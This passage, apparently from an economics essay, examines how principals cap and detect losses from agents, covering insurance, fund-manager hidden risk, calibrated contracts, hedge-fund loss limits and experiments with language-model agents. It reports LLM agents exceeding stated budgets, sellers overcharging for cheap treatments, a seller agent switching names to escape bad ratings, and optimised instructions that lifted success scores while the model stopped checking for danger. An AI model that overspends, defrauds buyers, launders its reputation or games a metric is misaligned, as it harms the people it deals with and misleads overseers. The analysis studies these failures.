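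Xu and colleagues propose basing premiums on a log of each task, what the agent could damage and what the customer could claim. A model that is harmless in a test system might be ruinous in a bank's accounts. In their simulated portfolio, charging every customer the same price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would have good reason to leave such a scheme, just as safe borrowers drop out when interest rates rise.

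An insurer can use the same log to set accurate premiums and to decide when to intervene to prevent an accident. Suppose an agent is about to take an action with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 claim, and a human review would halve that chance. The review would prevent $50 of claims on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs $15. If the chance were only 0.1%, the review would prevent $5 of claims on average, and the agent should go ahead without it. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of rule on records of 1,000 real coding tasks and found that it reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They estimated the losses with fixed rules because no body of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet.

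An insurer that can block an agent's actions is much like a principal. It would pay for the loss, so it has a reason to limit what the agent may do, even when the agent's owner has little to lose. It could make a payment mandate or a restricted permission a condition of the policy.

Widespread use of the same model makes this harder. Suppose an insurer covers a million users, who normally cost it an average of $10 each a year. In one year out of a hundred, a faulty update affects everyone and raises the average to $1,000. The insurer pays $10 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a bad one. Adding another million users doubles both figures, so a bad year still costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for such failures. Limits and exclusions would leave the excess loss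 with policyholders and their victims, while a public backstop would pass it to taxpayers.

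## Whether a principal can weed out bad agents whose losses are capped

A spending limit caps an agent's losses, but the agent stays in place until the principal notices a problem and replaces it. The principal often has little to judge the agent by except a record of gains and losses. An agent that does not bear the losses from its failures can make that record look better than it should.

### Imitating skill with a hidden risk

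Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how fund managers can appear skilled when they are not in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). Suppose a manager with no skill puts a client's $1 million into a bet with a 10% chance of losing everything each year. If the odds are fair, the bet earns about 11% in each year it doesn't fail, because a 90% chance of $1,111,111 is worth $1 million. The manager adds nothing on average, but until the bet fails, his results match those of someone with the skill to earn an extra 11% a year. His chance of going five years without a loss is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

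Waiting helps the client less than one might expect. Suppose one manager in ten is skilled and never has a losing year, while the other nine use the bet. After five clean years, the chance that a surviving manager is skilled rises from 10% to only 16%. The chance doesn't pass 50% until 21 clean years.

The imitator can also fake a smaller extra return. To fake an extra return of r a year, he needs a bet that fails with probability r/(1 + r), and he will last n years with probability 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. If he fakes an extra 5% a year, his chance of lasting five years is 78%.

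The fund manager profits because he does not share the loss. Suppose he takes a fifth of each year's gain and the client withdraws the rest, so the fund starts every year with $1 million. He earns $22,222 in each clean year and can expect nine clean years before the bet fails, for a total of $200,000 in fees. If he also had to bear a fifth of the eventual $1 million loss, his $200,000 share would cancel his expected fees, and he would have no reason to make the bet.

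Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. For example, if the client holds back a bonus for five years, this manager still has a 59% chance of collecting it. The client would learn more from seeing the fund's holdings, since a fund that has bet everything on one event is easy to recognise before the event happens.

### Taking away the money instead of fining the agent

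Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, gives a partial answer. He starts with a full-liability contract, under which the agent receives a fraction α of whatever it earns beyond a default investment and pays the same fraction of any shortfall. He then replaces the payments from the agent with control over how much money the agent manages.

The principal keeps two running totals. The first, R₁, is the amount by which the agent's pay so far exceeds a fraction α of what it has actually earned for the principal. The second, R₂, is the gain the principal has missed by not putting all the money behind the agent's advice, counted from whichever starting date makes it largest. The share of the money that the agent controls in the next period is

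λ = αR₂⁺ / (R₁⁺ + αR₂⁺)

where the plus sign means that a negative total counts as zero. If the agent has not been overpaid, it controls everything and receives α of any gain. Otherwise it works for nothing.

Suppose α is 20% and the agent's advice, if applied to all the money, would gain $100 every year except the second, when it would lose $100.

| Year | Result of the advice | Share controlled | Pay | Overpaid so far | Gain missed so far |
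|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$100 | 100% | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | −$100 | 100% | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| 3 | +$100 | 0% | $0 | $20 | $100 |
| 4 | +$100 | 50% | $0 | $10 | $150 |
| 5 | +$100 | 75% | $0 | −$5 | $175 |
| 6 | +$100 | 100% | $20 | −$5 | $175 |

The agent makes up for the bad year by working three years without pay instead of paying a fine. It gets the money back only as its advice succeeds on paper, so an agent whose advice kept losing would never get any back.

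Chassang proves that the principal does nearly as well under this contract as under full liability, provided there are enough periods. The overpayment after N periods is at most √N times the agent's share of the largest possible one-period loss. For the manager with the hidden bet, that share is $200,000. Over 100 years, the limit would be $2 million, or $20,000 a year, which is almost his whole fee. Over 10,000 periods with the same stakes, it would be only $2,000 a period. The contract therefore suits an agent that makes thousands of decisions much better than one that fails once a decade.

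The calibrated contract also protects the principal from some agents that do not respond to incentives. Chassang considers an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while, perhaps because it is temporarily irrational or someone has bribed it. Such an agent might keep losing money even if full liability made it bear the losses. The calibrated contract limits the damage by taking money out of the agent's control. In the long run, the principal does about as well as if the default investment had replaced the agent's choices during any stretch that turned out badly.

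Suppose a firm applied this contract to the courier agent, using "keep the current contract" as the default and counting only money. The first $2 fee would leave the agent with a net loss, and its control would fall to zero. Its later proposals would each lose another $2 on paper, so it would never regain control. The firm would stop the money pump after one round without knowing anything about circular preferences. But if the firm added up all of the agent's work each month, a $50 saving on stationery would hide 25 such fees.

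The method works only if the principal can observe the results of a default and can score advice that nobody followed. Share prices make both possible, but a company that hires one job applicant on an agent's advice never finds out how the other applicants would have done.

### Dismissal at a loss limit

Some trading firms use a cruder version of the same idea. Multistrategy hedge funds divide their capital among many separate teams of traders, called pods. According to Bloomberg's *BlueCrest, Millennium Pods Faced Quick Closure After Turmoil* (2024), these funds often withdraw part of a pod's capital after a 5% loss and sack traders after a 7% loss. Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing trades* reports that one such firm, Millennium Management, may halve a pod's buying power after a 5% loss and dismiss its manager after a 7.5% loss.

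A Millennium team with $100 million could therefore lose $5 million before the firm cut its capital and another $2.5 million before dismissal. The firm's loss would stop at about $7.5 million if it could sell the team's positions in time. This limit caps the principal's loss, and the firm also dismisses the person who made the decisions when losses reach it.

To see how well such a rule sorts traders, suppose each trader's yearly results vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 5% of the original capital. The firm permanently halves a trader's capital after a 5% loss and dismisses the trader after a 7.5% loss, both measured from the starting capital. The last row shows a trader with no skill who uses a hidden bet to fake a 5% annual gain.

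| Trader | Dismissed within one year | Dismissed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 5% a year on average | Less than 1% | 2% |
| Breaks even on average | 5% | 32% |
| Loses 5% a year on average | 23% | 92% |
| Fakes a 5% gain with a rare disaster | 5% | 18% |

The rule removes nearly all the losing traders within four years and hardly any of the good ones. But it also rewards hidden risk, because a trader with no skill has an 82% chance of lasting four years if he fakes his gains, compared with 68% if he trades honestly. When the hidden bet fails, the loss can pass 7.5% before anyone has time to sell. A firm that relies on loss limits therefore also needs to check its traders' positions.

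Loss limits can also remove people for bad luck. Bloomberg reports that at least six traders at Millennium, Balyasny and BlueCrest had their positions liquidated or their teams closed when a sharp rise in the yen disrupted markets in early August 2024. Markets had largely recovered by the end of the month. One investment manager told Bloomberg that forced sales at several firms at once can make a market fall worse. Multistrategy funds have still earned about 9% a year since 1998, with much smaller swings than US shares. Bloomberg partly credits their practice of frequently removing traders, although these funds differ from others in many ways.

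Firms do not always apply the limits automatically. eFinancialCareers' *The ex-Citi & Goldman Sachs traders…* describes two managers who kept their jobs although their teams were reportedly down $900 million over three months. They had made billions for the firm in earlier years, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation for their losses than for a newcomer's.

Rival firms seem to reason in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Fund Traders on a Bad Streak Are Hottest Recruits Around* (2025) reports that leading funds have been hiring managers who lost tens of millions of dollars elsewhere, because of their earlier results. One of them moved from Millennium to Schonfeld after an $80 million loss, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds poach loss-making traders amid intensifying talent war*. Like the failed founder who opens another firm, a dismissed trader can take the same policy to a new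 employer.

### Overspending and weak bargaining by AI agents

A principal can watch a software agent more closely than it can watch a trader, because it can log every offer the agent makes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, created such a record by having nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer was told to refuse any deal above its budget and the seller any deal below the wholesale cost, but nothing enforced these limits.

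Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, but it went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell mainly on users with little money.

This is the easiest flaw for a principal to fix, because a payment mandate would have blocked each of these deals and recorded which agent had attempted it.

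Weak bargaining is harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues compared deals where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, with deals where one side used a weaker model. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. On a $1,000 purchase, 2% is only $20, and the payment goes through normally.

Suppose a firm wants to identify the weaker of two buying agents from its accounts, but the prices they pay for similar goods vary by about $100 for unrelated reasons. The firm would need about 100 purchases by each agent to detect a $20 difference between them, by the rule used earlier for separating a steady loss from luck. It could save time by sending both agents to the same sellers in a trial, as Zhu and colleagues essentially did.

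Buyers with the largest budgets also got discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets, because they tended to accept the first offer they could afford. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked, and then paid more than the list price. A generous cap can therefore cause losses even when they stay far below the cap. One remedy would be to tell the agent a lower limit than the one the payment system enforces.

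### Fraud that buyers tolerate

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have also had trouble with dishonest sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four sellers and four buyers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, trade in a market similar to car repair. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained $10 minus the price. A buyer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

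The sellers nearly always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, unless their instructions told them to care about buyers. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered the higher price to between $4 and $6, and buyers who had stayed out at first began to trade. They responded to the price without considering the sellers' incentives. At $5, a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment gains $5 half the time and loses $5 the other half, so staying out would be better.

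The buyers had a record of their earlier results, and in some markets they could also recognise individual sellers, so they could try to avoid those who had cheated them. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, the four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers, compared with $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Fraud remained common in both cases.

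Buyers could detect some of this fraud. A buyer who pays and still has the problem knows that the seller chose the wrong treatment. But a buyer whose problem is fixed for a high price cannot tell whether the seller did the expensive work or overcharged for the cheap work, no matter how many rounds of their own results they have.

Changing the sellers' instructions had a larger effect than giving buyers more information. Sellers rarely cheated when told to care about fairness, or to care about the buyer's payoff as much as their own, although those given the second instruction lost about $60 in total. In single-round markets, when a rule required sellers to fix the buyer's problem, under-treatment ended and every buyer took part. A buyer's budget cannot do this, because it limits how much a dishonest seller can take but gives the seller no reason to be honest.

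A seller can also escape a bad record by changing its name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest agent controlled several of the twelve sellers. When fewer than 30% of the recent ratings for one of its sellers were positive, the agent replaced that seller's name with a new one that started with a rating of 80%. Each abandoned name would look like a bad seller leaving the market, even though the same agent was still selling under other names.

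Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while dishonest sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%. Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 avoided most of the fraud but did not use this difference in ratings systematically. When nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, those nine took between 10% and 17% of the revenue. In a market with six dishonest sellers, instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating reduced the dishonest sellers' share by about 30%.

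In another of Karten and colleagues' experiments, five firms running on the same model competed to sell a single product for a simulated year. A firm that ran out of cash left for good. When each consumer compared three firms, 87% of the Gemini firms, 67% of the GPT firms and none of the Claude firms went bankrupt. The bankruptcies mostly came after firms undercut one another below cost. The figures come from only three runs per model, but the differences are large.

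Bankruptcy could not improve the policies within any of these markets, because all five firms had the same policy. The firms that survived the price wars went on to charge more than three times the cost of the product. A principal choosing between models would learn much more by comparing the markets.

### Testing an agent before it loses money

A good record can also mislead when no one intends it to. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studied pairs of agents that each had to choose from a list of options, one of which was secretly dangerous. An agent could pay a fee and give up a small reward to find out which of its partner's options was dangerous and send a warning. The pair succeeded only if both agents chose the best safe option.

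An automated method repeatedly rewrote the instructions for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to improve its score. The pair's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model checked for danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most attractive option had always been the dangerous one, so the new instructions could raise the success rate by steering the model away from it. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern, and to zero when he made the least attractive option the dangerous one.

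A principal who looked only at results would have kept these instructions and perhaps copied them to other agents. Had the principal read a log of what the model did, they would have seen that it had almost stopped checking.

Malenfant also tested whether models respond predictably to incentives. With the partner's behaviour fixed, an agent that wants only to maximise its own payoff should check for danger if its share of the team's reward is above 0.35 + k, where k is the fee for checking. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never checking just below the threshold and always checking just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where checking lowered its payoff, although it correctly answered every question about which choice paid more.

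Fable's behaviour departs from the goal it was given, but this is not evidence of incoherence, because an agent that always puts its partner's safety first has a consistent aim. The models sometimes mentioned that aim in their explanations. Such an agent is also prudent, but a principal that compared only the agents' own payoffs would replace Fable with Sol.

To find incoherence, a principal would have to look for cycles in an agent's preferences. The study of latent orderings found structured inconsistency in language models' choices, and Andrews and Sarkar calculated how much a trader could extract from models' stated odds, but neither study had anyone trade with the models. A firm could do this by offering its purchasing agent the courier scheme with pretend money. It would need to observe trades because an agent with circular preferences may still refuse to pay for a contract it has already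 held. Because the money is not real, the firm can continue the test past the spending limit and measure the whole loss.

The courier agent would fail such a test on its first three contracts. An agent with rarer cycles would take longer to catch. Ten contracts can form 120 groups of three, so a firm could test them all. A firm with thousands of contracts could test a random sample instead. If 1% of the groups contain a cycle, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The firm would also have to repeat its questions, since a model may answer the same question differently.

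### Which flaws a record of losses reveals

Loss records work best for flaws that cause frequent, recognizable losses that can be traced to a particular agent. The courier scheme meets all three conditions because every $2 fee appears in the purchase log. Deals over budget also meet them if the payment system records those deals.

The cap removes some of this information. If the courier agent reaches its $200 limit, the log will show 100 fees and one refused payment, whether the seller would have stopped there or continued for another 900 rounds. A single large mistake is easier to measure, because the log shows the full $2,000 of a refused advertising order. A principal will therefore learn more about large mistakes if it ranks its agents by what they tried to spend rather than by what they lost.

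Weak bargaining and overcharging are common but do not look like losses, because the principal sees only a completed purchase at a plausible price. To detect them, the principal has to find out what another agent would have paid or what work the seller actually did. Either inquiry costs money, and, as with repairs, fewer inquiries are worth paying for when the cap is tighter.

A hidden gamble can go years without producing a loss for the principal to examine. When it fails, a $500 cap can make a $10,000 loss look the same as a $500 mistake. Damage to other people may not appear in the principal's accounts. Harsher penalties will not deter an agent that can never lose more than its budget, so the principal has to inspect the agent's positions or permissions beforehand.

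Once someone starts exploiting an agent's circular preferences as a money pump, a principal can detect them more easily than a hidden gamble. Until then, the principal cannot detect them from any record of losses.
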